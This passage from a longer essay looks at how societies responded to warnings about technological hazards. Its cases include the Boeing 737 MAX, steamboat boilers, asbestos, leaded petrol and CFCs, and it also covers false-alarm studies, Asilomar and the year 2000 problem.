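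The committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes what followed. On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor, previously used on an older 737, to a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling on the flight deck, recognised the problem and had the crew cut power to the stabiliser. After landing, the captain reported several warning messages but did not mention that the crew had cut the power. The next day MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people. On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157.

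Some critics blamed the airlines and their pilots. Lion Air did have a poor safety record, and the European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016. However, the two pilots of the Lion Air flight that crashed had more than 9,000 hours on 737s between them, and the Ethiopian captain had over 5,500. The crew on the 28 October flight did recover, but that may have taken a third person with no other duties.

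Boeing had used a system of the same name on the KC-46, a military tanker. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing told regulators that the tanker's record was sufficient evidence for the MAX, although the two versions differed in important ways. The tanker's version, for example, compared two sensors. Boeing repeated the mistake made with the Therac-25 and Ariane 5, which was to trust a component whose good record depended partly on the original machine around it. Leveson and Turner had warned in 1993 that reusing software does not guarantee safety in the new system.

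### Warnings about the 737 MAX

Boeing employees raised the right concerns about MCAS early. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. AirInsight (2020), summarising the committee's findings, reports that Boeing dismissed such concerns or dealt with them inadequately.

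The FAA's role is less straightforward. Its managers overruled their own engineers during certification, but the best-documented dispute was about the risk that debris from a burst engine might cut the rudder cables, which played no part in either crash. The dispute shows how the FAA treated dissent, but it was not a warning about MCAS. The agency's engineers knew too little to give one, because Boeing withheld crucial information about MCAS from the FAA, airlines and pilots, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Boeing's own employees also did certification work on the FAA's behalf.

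The FAA had a much clearer warning after the Lion Air crash, when its own analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or roughly one every three years. The FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. At a constant rate of one crash every three years, the chance of another within the 132 days before the second crash would have been about 11 per cent, and the small size of the fleet made it lower than that. The estimate was probably too optimistic, but even if it was right, the FAA was accepting a substantial risk of another crash before the fix was ready.

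Commercial pressure on Boeing is well documented. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports the committee's finding that competition with Airbus's more fuel-efficient A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and keep to its production schedule. Modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft, and it let airlines avoid costly simulator training for pilots who already flew the 737. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots turned out to need that training, so it had a direct financial reason to present MCAS as a minor feature, and it removed MCAS from the pilots' manual.

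This doesn't show that Boeing's managers knowingly traded lives for money. Levin (2020) reports in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* that the crashes led to billions of dollars in losses, so a firm that understood the danger would have had ample financial reason to connect the second sensor. As with Challenger, managers must have underestimated the risk. The pressure probably contributed, because studying MCAS more thoroughly could have led to the training requirement that Boeing wanted to avoid. Levin also reports that investigators found deception by the company, which goes beyond misjudging risk.

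Democratic staff wrote the committee's report. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules, and the committee answered that two crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the rules were flawed. According to the committee's own fact sheet, however, the aircraft broke a requirement about sensors. In that case it was not fully compliant, and the FAA had failed to enforce a good rule.

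The MAX returned to service from late 2020 with its larger engines and with MCAS. The software now compares both sensors, activates only once per event and cannot overpower the pilots. The FAA now requires simulator training, and in December 2020 Congress passed a law that gives the agency more control over company employees who do certification work. Boeing could therefore have made the aircraft much safer from the start without giving up its fuel efficiency, though this would have taken more money and time.

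### What inquiries leave out

The inquiries looked for commercial pressure to very different degrees. The House committee investigated for 18 months, obtained about 600,000 pages of records and heard from whistleblowers. The Ariane board worked for about five weeks, and its task was to find technical causes, review the tests and recommend repairs. The Therac-25 had no official inquiry. Only the House committee documented strong commercial pressure, which may reflect differences between the organisations, but may also reflect how thoroughly each case was investigated.

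All three cases are also in this section because something failed. Suppose engineers carry 1,000 old faults into more capable machines. In 990 cases nothing changes, in 7 the new machine has better protection and the fault becomes harmless, and in 3 the fault causes a disaster. Inquiries would describe only the 3, and a reader of their reports could conclude that greater capability always makes old faults worse. The Ariane board hints at the missing cases when it says that reviews in a programme of that size successfully handle "literally thousands" of problems and potential failures.

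The same selection affects the warnings. The 2015 question about a single sensor would have stood out less if Boeing's engineers were asking many other questions about the aircraft.

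## Four technologies followed over decades: steamboat boilers, asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs

An accident inquiry works backwards from a disaster, while a history that follows one technology for decades also covers the years without disasters and shows how long people took to act on a warning. Of the four technologies here, only steamboat boilers did harm by malfunctioning. Asbestos, leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, once common in spray cans and refrigerators) did harm while working as their makers intended, so for them an "error" means a harmful exposure.

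### Steamboat boilers

Steamboats on the Mississippi and its tributaries used high-pressure engines, which suited a region with plenty of fuel but little capital or skilled labour. After the basic design settled in the late 1830s, builders mainly added power, fitting up to seven boilers on a boat. Most explosions happened at or near a dock. The pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did, but crews kept the fires burning to save time. As the water level fell, the exposed metal overheated and weakened.

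In 1824 a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Aetna* killed 13 people in New York harbour, but Congress did not pass a bill to look into banning high-pressure boilers. After an explosion near Memphis killed about 60 people in 1830, the government paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to investigate. Between 1831 and 1836 its team tested boilers, blowing some up in a quarry. Many people believed that overheated water broke down into hydrogen, which then exploded. The team disproved this and showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. But the Institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few boatmen knew of it until the Patent Office reprinted long extracts in 1849.

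Congress passed its first steamboat law in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded and killed 151 people. Inspectors lived on $5 fees from boat owners and had no standards to apply. The law also made an explosion evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because most owners had too little money to pay damages, as in Shavell's model. The much stronger law of 1852 capped the working pressure, required a yearly test at one and a half times that pressure, and let inspectors license engineers. Eastern owners tended to oppose legislation, while western owners wanted reform, partly so that the government would pay for the inspections.

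Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, combined records of explosions on the western rivers with estimates of the miles that passengers and crew travelled. Grouping their yearly figures lets us examine exposure, error rate and severity separately.

| Period | Person-miles a year | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per explosion | Deaths a year |
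|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–34 | 0.15 billion | 28 | 8 | 33 |
| 1835–44 | 0.7 billion | 14 | 10 | 97 |
| 1845–52 | 1.5 billion | 9 | 12 | 149 |
| 1853–60 | 2.6 billion | 2 | 12 | 72 |

From the first period to the last, the rate of steamboat boiler explosions fell about twelvefold, but deaths per explosion rose by about 60 per cent. Travel grew 17-fold, so yearly deaths still doubled. The rise in deaths per explosion fits the claim that errors grow more damaging as technologies become more capable, but higher steam pressure may not be the reason, because boats also grew and carried more passengers for their size. A congressional report of 1832 found more injuries from low-pressure boilers than from high-pressure ones, although it did not adjust for how many of each were in use.

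The 1838 law had no detectable effect on steamboat boiler explosions. After the 1852 law, there were 47 explosions in 1853–60, compared with about 131 if the earlier trend had continued. The expected number was more than four times the actual number in 1853, but less than twice it in 1860. Some of the improvement may be due to a pump that kept working while the boat was docked, which had spread shortly before the 1852 law. Langlois and colleagues suggest that government research may have done more for safety than regulation did, but the research was reprinted in 1849, too close to the 1852 law for anyone to separate their effects.

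Contemporary figures are less reliable. According to *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven boiler explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the act. Explosions on the western rivers killed only 238 people in the whole of 1852, so the higher figure, if correct, must include other waters or other kinds of accident. In a letter to Scientific American, printed as *The New Steamboat Law*, a supporter of the law boasted that no passenger had died on the Mississippi system in its first seven months. A few years later, Scientific American's *Mississippi Explosions* reported a disaster that had killed perhaps 250 people, and blamed poor enforcement. Explosions caused only 80 of the 474 steamboat deaths in 1860, according to Scientific American's *Loss of Life by Steamboats in 1860*.

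The worst explosion happened under the stronger law. In April 1865 the *Sultana* left Vicksburg with more than 2,000 people aboard, mostly Union soldiers just released from Confederate prisons, although its legal capacity was 376. A mechanic had wanted to replace damaged boiler plates, but the captain settled for a quicker patch. The boilers exploded near Memphis, killing between about 1,100 and 1,800 people, roughly 90 to 150 times the average for an explosion in the 1850s. Overcrowding explains most of that difference. The captain had partly heeded the warning about the plates, but the army paid for each man carried, which gave him an obvious reason to choose the quicker repair.

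Boilers on land went without a comparable code for much longer. Massachusetts adopted one in 1908. According to Design World, companies called such rules government overreach, and some opposed limits on steam pressure, which would have restricted what their boilers could do.

### Asbestos

Asbestos insulates well and doesn't burn. Mining of white asbestos began in Canada in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers had developed more than 100 products from it. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the sharp, glass-like dust from asbestos was injuring workers. The next year a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten men from his workroom. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906 but added that factories were now more careful about dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial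 diseases, and nobody checked what had happened to the other nine men. By 1918 American and Canadian insurers were declining to cover asbestos workers.

In *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg call Murray's mistake the "latency lacuna". The diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, so anyone who is ill today breathed in the dust years ago, when factories were usually dustier. Manufacturers could always say that conditions had improved since then, and it would take decades to show that the improvement wasn't enough.

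In 1930 the factory inspectors Merewether and Price published the first health study of asbestos workers. Of the 363 people they studied, a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The share was 66 per cent among those with at least 20 years in the job and zero among those with less than four. These figures were probably too low, because the study left out anyone who had already quit through illness. According to the Factory Department's *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression*, most of the industry could install ventilation without serious difficulty, but textile factories would need a lot of experimentation first.

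Britain's asbestos rules of 1931 were the first in the world. They covered only parts of manufacturing, not the builders and insulation workers who used asbestos, and led to just two prosecutions by 1968. Bartrip's *Too little too late* describes a broad agreement among historians that the rules came long after people understood the hazard. Hindsight may contribute to that agreement, but Deane's report and the insurers' refusals are records from the time.

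Companies also hid evidence. In the 1950s the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at Turner Brothers, a leading British manufacturer, had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, and the firm's directors tried to stop him from publishing. In the United States, Prospect reports, Johns-Manville hid workers' health records from them. When the American doctor Irving Selikoff could not get company records, he used a trade union's and found asbestosis in 339 of 392 insulation workers with at least 20 years of exposure. Much of what historians know about Turner Brothers' parent company comes from an archive that emerged through American lawsuits. Tweedale's *Magic Mineral to Killer Dust* draws on that archive.

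Asbestos had benefits. In 1967 *The Lancet* argued that it could save more lives than it endangered, for example by preventing fires. But American oil refineries had been using mineral wool as insulation since the 1940s. Asbestos was cheap partly because its makers paid for so little of the damage it caused. Turner Brothers' yearly profits reached almost £9 million in 1965, while its compensation to a widow could be as low as £1 a week. Britain banned all asbestos in 1999, and the European Union required its members to do so by 2005. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 victims.

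### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors (GM) wanted engines with higher compression, which get more work out of each gallon of fuel. But higher compression caused "knock", in which the fuel ignites too early. Thomas Midgley, a GM chemist, found that adding tetraethyl lead to the fuel prevented knock. In 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would linger over busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked GM about this, Midgley replied that the company had considered the question seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923.

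In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within days, some after hallucinating, and another 35 became severely ill. New York banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General held a conference on it. One speaker there said tetraethyl lead had already killed 11 people and poisoned 149 (United States Public Health Service, *Proceedings of a Conference*, 1925).

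Robert Kehoe, the toxicologist who spoke for the industry, promised that sales would stop at once if anyone demonstrated an actual hazard to the public. But he argued that such a useful material should not go "into the discard on the basis of opinions". Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that adding lead to all American petrol would spread 50,000 tons of lead a year, and said that somebody must first prove this was not poisonous.

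Kehoe had some reason to be sceptical of reported cases. After the newspaper stories, a filling-station worker was told that his bad teeth might be due to leaded petrol, when he had an ordinary gum infection. But the proof Kehoe demanded could come only from exposing the public to leaded petrol for years. A Pennsylvania labour official openly objected that investigators couldn't get the information they needed if sales stopped.

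The makers suspended sales while a committee examined 252 workers over seven months. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that wider use might cause chronic disease and urged the government to keep investigating. The government did not, and Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that the industry funded all research on the additive for the next 40 years. Kehoe, who dominated that research, found lead even in Mexican farmers who lived far from any factory and concluded that it was natural in the body and harmless at that level.

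The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged this in 1965. He had found lead contamination everywhere while measuring the age of the Earth, and he concluded that people carried hundreds of times more lead than their pre-industrial ancestors. Kehoe had been right that ordinary people's bodies contained lead, which Aub had denied in 1925, but wrong to infer that the lead was natural. Kehoe recommended publishing Patterson's paper so that critics could demolish it. Patterson then lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

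In 1979 Herbert Needleman used milk teeth from more than 2,000 children to link higher lead levels to a loss of about 5 IQ points. The industry dismissed this loss as small, but when a population's average IQ falls from 100 to 95, the share of people below 70 rises from 2.3 to 4.8 per cent and the share above 130 falls from 2.3 to 1 per cent. Needleman took part in the dispute that he and Gee describe, so their account of the industry's motives is not neutral.

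By then GM had already turned against lead, because lead ruins catalytic converters, and GM had announced in 1970 that its cars would have them. It had sold its share of the business in 1962. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also wanted a rule based on health, in case somebody invented a converter that tolerated lead. The EPA issued one in 1973, and an appeals court upheld it in 1976. Over the next four years, lead use in American petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

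Midgley had known of an alternative from the start. In 1921 he drove a car fuelled with petrol containing 30 per cent alcohol to an engineers' meeting and praised the fuel. By 1925 he and his superior, Charles Kettering, were denying that any alternative existed. Alcohol would have cost more; Midgley estimated $2 a gallon for fuel made from farm waste. Kovarik explains in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* that historians could not easily check the denial because almost no company documents on the subject were in public archives until 1991.

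### CFCs

Midgley also helped to develop CFCs in the late 1920s. They made refrigerators safer for their owners because, unlike the ammonia and sulphur dioxide they replaced, they neither burned nor poisoned people. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California warned in *Nature* that CFCs drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The reaction then releases the chlorine again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland predicted this loss of ozone from chemistry, before anyone had observed it.

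DuPont, the largest producer, called the theory unproven. Like Kehoe in 1925, it promised to stop if credible evidence showed a danger to health. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978 without waiting for that evidence, and a few other countries took similar steps. CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans because manufacturers could switch to cheap hydrocarbon gases or hand pumps. World production fell for a few years, then rose again as other uses grew.

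In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. DuPont supported international limits in 1986, and the next year governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve production of the main CFCs. They signed before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the Antarctic loss. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman still refused a request from three senators to stop production. Later that month, after a panel led by NASA reported losses over the northern hemisphere too, the company announced it would phase out CFCs. Later amendments turned the treaty's cuts into a full ban.

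DuPont had a commercial reason to change as well as the new evidence. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that it expected to profit from a ban, because it was well placed to sell the substitutes, and CFCs brought in only a few per cent of its revenue. It had cut back its work on substitutes around 1980, when the threat of further regulation receded, and resumed it when that threat returned. By 1988 the evidence and DuPont's commercial interest favoured the same decision, so we can't tell from this case what it would have done if a ban had simply cost it money.

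The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that action since 1987 prevents 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Such an estimate depends on an assumption about how much CFC production would have grown without that action.

### How long action took

The table counts a rule as effective if it substantially reduced exposure or accidents.

| Technology | In use from | First credible warning | First effective rule | Delay | Estimated harm |
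|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1810s | 1824, *Aetna* explosion | 1852, second American law | 28 years | About 2,500 deaths from explosions on the western rivers, 1825–52 |
| Asbestos | 1879 | 1898, Deane's report | 1969, new British factory rules | 71 years (101 to the ban) | 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the EU over 35 years, forecast around 2000 |
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1922, Clark's letter | 1973, EPA rule | 51 years (99 to the last country) | 1.2 million early deaths a year avoided by the phase-out |
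| CFCs | About 1930 | 1974, Molina and Rowland | 1978, American aerosol ban | 4 years (13 to the treaty) | 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts avoided |

The harm figures are not comparable, because only the first is a count. The leaded petrol figure, from a 2011 study by Peter Tsai and Thomas Hatfield, is extrapolated to the whole world.

The delays also depend on the choice of dates. If the 1930 study was the first credible warning about asbestos and the 1931 rules count as effective, the delay was one year. CFCs look much less like a success when the delay is measured from first use. Although the response to the warning was quick, the warning came so late that CFCs had been on the market for more than 50 years before the Montreal Protocol, about as long as leaded petrol had been before the EPA's rule.

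Visible harm gets attention, but it doesn't guarantee an effective law. Both steamboat laws followed spectacular explosions, and the first still achieved nothing. With leaded petrol, the workers' deaths in 1924 led to a suspension of sales within about seven months, while the slower poisoning of the public went unregulated for half a century. CFCs don't fit this pattern, because the first bans came before anyone had seen any damage.

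Mineral wool could replace asbestos and alcohol could replace lead in petrol, but having a substitute wasn't enough either. Who would profit from the substitute seems to have mattered more. Needleman recalled a DuPont representative telling him, over a good deal of wine, that the company wouldn't spend $100 million on replacing lead because its economists expected petrol sales to level off. This is one man's memory of a dinner, but it fits what DuPont did about CFCs, where it expected a large market for the replacement.

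The cases also differed in who controlled the evidence and who was harmed. Asbestos and lead companies held the health records or paid for the research, and the decisive challenges came from people with other sources, such as Selikoff's union files and Patterson's ice cores. Boiler explosions were public, and the theory that CFCs destroy ozone came from a university. Asbestos mostly harmed workers and lead mostly harmed children, while thinner ozone threatened everyone, including voters in the countries that made CFCs.

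Four cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, because CFCs differ from asbestos and leaded petrol in nearly all these ways. The cases are well known because the warnings turned out to be true. The accounts by Gee and Greenberg and by Needleman and Gee come from the European Environment Agency's collections of such warnings.

### Damage per use and growth in use

In three of the four cases, the growth in harm came mainly from wider use. On steamboats, deaths per billion person-miles fell from about 220 to 28 between the first and last periods in the table, even as deaths per explosion rose. Leaded petrol didn't get much more poisonous either. The limit on the additive rose by only a third, from 3 cubic centimetres per gallon in 1926 to 4 in 1959. But Americans burned far more gallons, and by the early 1970s their cars emitted about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year, roughly four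 times what Aub had feared. The damage per gram may even have been greatest at first, because later studies found that much of the IQ loss occurs at very low levels of lead in the blood.

Asbestos production grew to about 2 million tonnes a year while factories became less dusty. But the same amount of dust did more damage to people who smoked. Gee and Greenberg report that asbestos alone raised the risk of lung cancer 5-fold, smoking alone 10-fold and the two together more than 50-fold, compared with the risk for a non-smoker who never worked with asbestos. Asbestos therefore added 4 times this baseline risk for a non-smoker and more than 40 times for a smoker, so the same exposure became more dangerous on average as smoking spread.

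The growing use of CFCs probably increased the damage each tonne did. Severe ozone loss over Antarctica began only after chlorine in the stratosphere had built up past a certain level, so a tonne released in the 1980s did more harm than one released in the 1950s.

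## Collections of past warnings, heeded and unheeded

The European Environment Agency (EEA), an EU body, has published two volumes of case studies that include asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs. Such collections cover many more technologies than a few long histories can, but what they show depends on the choice of cases.

### The European Environment Agency's cases

*Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001) collects 14 case studies of hazards, including X-rays, benzene, overfishing and BSE ("mad cow disease"). An expert on each hazard was asked when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators did about it, what that cost or saved, and what others could learn from it. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the experts were also asked to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times", which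 should limit hindsight bias.

The volume's closing chapter, the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, reports that effective action often came decades after the warning, and sometimes more than a century after. It reports that this was partly because existing information often didn't reach the people who could act, or they discounted it. The chapter names four cases (asbestos, industrial chemicals called PCBs, pollution of the Great Lakes, and sulphur dioxide) in which decision-makers effectively ignored warnings because of short-term economic and political interests.

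Governments with no product to sell made similar mistakes. British officials identified BSE in 1986 and reassured the public that there was no evidence of cows passing it to their calves. They took the lack of evidence as a sign of safety, but research on the question began only in 1989, and it eventually found that cows did pass it on.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added 20 case studies and put more blame on companies, attributing most of the historical harms to "irresponsible corporations". The editors chose topics with advice from several bodies, including the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy co-founded by Irving Selikoff, the doctor who documented asbestosis in American insulation workers. Many authors had been involved in the disputes they described, so they knew the material well but were also more likely than most to think the warnings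 deserved more attention.

The editors mostly looked for warnings that had proved true. Nick Meynen, an environmental campaigner who thinks the EEA's conclusions are too mild, points out that climate change was left out of the 2001 volume to avoid controversy. The second volume includes some successes, and PreventionWeb's *The cost of ignoring the warning signs* counts five stories that show the benefits of a quick response. But the cases were chosen for their lessons, so five successes among them don't show how often people respond quickly.

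### Four false alarms out of 88

For the 2001 volume, the editors asked industry for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, and received none they considered suitable. The 2013 volume therefore opens with Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which examines whether regulators often overreact when they follow the precautionary principle. This principle holds that authorities may act against a plausible serious danger before science has proved it.

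They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They confirmed a case only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk, for example with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist. They relied on reviews by international bodies where they could, then national reviews, then journal articles.

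| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, which harmed mountain forests in the eastern United States |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Brain tumours from long-term use of mobile phones |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power, where critics overlooked waste and cost |
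| The precaution could create another risk | 6 | Banning nitrites in meat, which prevent botulism |
| Confirmed false alarm | 4 | Saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people |

The other three confirmed cases were American decisions on swine flu, food irradiation and a corn disease. In January 1976 a new flu strain resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one of them. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone in the country. The flu never came back, but about 40 million people had been vaccinated by the time officials suspended the programme in December. By then officials had reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people.

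The decision may still have been reasonable. The 1968 pandemic, the milder of the previous two, had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss that large, it was worth $135 million as long as the chance of a pandemic was above 3.5 per cent, or above 7 per cent if it could have prevented only half the loss. This calculation leaves out the vaccine's side effects, which nobody expected. Hansen and Tickner also think the decision was not obviously wrong at the time, although one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic.

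### The critics' case

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored true warnings. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had published an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, in a risk journal. Louis Anthony Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that they called risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts.

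One case on the list is hard to classify. In 1998 the authorities in Sydney told residents to boil their tap water after tests indicated large numbers of a parasite. Hansen and Tickner classify the case as a real risk, but surveys found no increase in illness, and scientists later disagreed about whether the parasite had been there.

The definition also excludes exaggerated warnings about real dangers. Critics of precaution complain about excessive rules against small dangers as well as rules against dangers that don't exist, but only warnings about nonexistent dangers can count as false alarms here. In an article published by Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance, a campaign group, objects that the definition counts a claim as a false alarm only if a regulator acted on it. That requirement is reasonable in a study of regulation, but a study of warnings would also need the claims that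 regulators didn't act on. The group also wrongly says that the study left open whether the MMR vaccine is linked to autism, when the chapter describes large studies that found no link.

The 32 open cases make the result very uncertain. Of the 32 settled cases, 28 were real risks and 4, or 12.5 per cent, were false alarms. If all the open cases proved harmless and regulators had acted on every one, the share of false alarms would be 36 out of 64, or 56 per cent. Neither figure estimates the share of all warnings that are false, because the 88 cases came largely from critics' lists, such as the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. The study is decent evidence that critics often call a warning false too soon, but it can't show that false warnings are rare.

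False alarms can also do harm that is hard to see. *Precaution (Of A Sort) Without Principle*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market campaign group, claims that excessive precaution has caused tens of thousands of deaths. Delays to food irradiation, which kills bacteria, could have caused some deaths. American regulators approved no new uses for more than a decade. If someone died of food poisoning that irradiation would have prevented, nobody would have blamed the death on a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner reply that better hygiene could have achieved much the same.

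### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, both former White House officials, look for the traits of people whose true warnings go unheeded. They call such people Cassandras, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Clarke, a former counter-terrorism chief there, had warned about al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 2001.

For their 2017 book *Warnings*, Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy chose seven disasters that an expert had predicted: Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, Hurricane Katrina, the rise of Islamic State, the Fukushima accident, Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, a mine explosion in West Virginia and the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009, the geologist Yukinobu Okamura told a Japanese safety panel that a tsunami in 869 had flooded the coast near Fukushima. The plant did not get adequate defences before the tsunami of 2011.

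From these cases they drew up a checklist covering the warning, the person giving it, the decision-makers and the critics. Decision-makers tend to ignore a warning if nothing like the predicted event has happened before or if nobody is clearly responsible for acting. The typical Cassandra is a proven expert who argues from data, feels personally responsible and may be hard to get along with. Money is only part of the explanation, since in at least four of the seven cases (Kuwait, Katrina, Islamic State and Madoff) the main people who failed to act were public officials.

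The checklist may describe ignored experts well and still be poor at identifying true warnings, because people who give false warnings can have the same traits. Suppose 5 per cent of warnings are true, and the checklist fits 90 per cent of people who give true warnings and 30 per cent of those who give false ones. Of 1,000 people who give warnings, it would fit 45 whose warnings are true and 285 whose warnings are false. A warning from someone who fits the checklist would therefore probably be false, although its 14 per cent chance of being true is nearly three times the average.

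Someone who gives a correct warning can still be wrong the next time. Meredith Whitney, the analyst in the chapter on the financial crisis, correctly warned in 2007 that Citigroup was short of capital. In 2010 she predicted 50 to 100 large defaults by American cities and other local governments, but they did not happen.

Clarke and Eddy also applied the checklist to seven dangers that had not yet materialised, including pandemics and AI. That is a better test, because they couldn't know the outcomes. Covid-19 appeared less than three years later, although many other people had warned of a pandemic.

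### Why disasters can't show how often people ignore warnings

Suppose organisations receive 1,000 warnings, of which 50 are true, and every disaster has a warning before it.

| | Heeded | Ignored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True warnings** | 20 | 30, each followed by a disaster | 50 |
| **False warnings** | 50 | 900 | 950 |
| **Total** | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Organisations heeded 20 of the 50 true warnings, and only 30 of the 930 warnings they ignored, about 3 per cent, ended in disaster. A researcher who studies only the 30 disasters will find an ignored warning before every one and miss the 20 disasters that heeded warnings averted. The researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that organisations always ignore warnings or that ignoring one usually ends badly.

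The researcher would find the same pattern if organisations had heeded 49 of the 50 true warnings, because an ignored warning would still have come before the only disaster. So finding a warning before every disaster is compatible with organisations ignoring almost any share of true warnings.

The organisations in the table can partly tell true warnings from false ones, since they heed 40 per cent of the true ones and 5 per cent of the false ones. They may still be ignoring too many. Acting on the 930 warnings they ignore would prevent 30 disasters, or one for every 31 precautions. That would be worthwhile if a disaster cost more than 31 times as much as a precaution, as a meltdown or a plane crash easily could.

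A second check that takes little effort would help more than acting on every warning. If it kept 90 per cent of the true warnings and dismissed 90 per cent of the false ones, the 930 would shrink to 27 true and 90 false, making nearly one in four true.

Frequent false alarms can also make people stop checking. In Walkerton, Ontario, tests of the drinking water had repeatedly found signs of contamination, but the operators and regulators did not fix the problem. Such results are usually not followed by an outbreak, so it is easy to stop worrying about them. In May 2000, heavy rain washed manure into a well, and 7 people died and more than 2,000 fell ill.

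### Asilomar

When a warning is heeded and no disaster follows, it is often hard to tell whether there was any danger. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms and multiply it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers to suspend the experiments that seemed most dangerous.

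About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA experiments could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health made similar precautions a condition of its funding.

This warning was heeded, but the danger now looks much smaller than people feared. In 1979 researchers reported that *E. coli* carrying DNA from a mouse virus was far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. Regulators relaxed the rules from the late 1970s, and nobody has traced an outbreak to ordinary recombinant DNA research since. If the original precautions had been what kept people safe, we would expect outbreaks after the rules were relaxed. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the pause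 a mistake. But it delayed most researchers by only months, and in 1974 nobody had the evidence that later justified relaxing the rules.

Asilomar is a weak test of whether people heed warnings when money is at stake. The scientists gave up time and perhaps the chance to publish first, but there was hardly any industry to protect. Genentech, one of the first companies to use recombinant DNA, was founded in 1976, the year after the conference.

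### The year 2000 problem

Many computer programs stored years as two digits to save memory, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments worldwide spent, by common estimates, $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs in the 1990s. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The US Senate committee that had followed the problem called its final report *Crisis Averted*, while others decided the problem had been a hoax.

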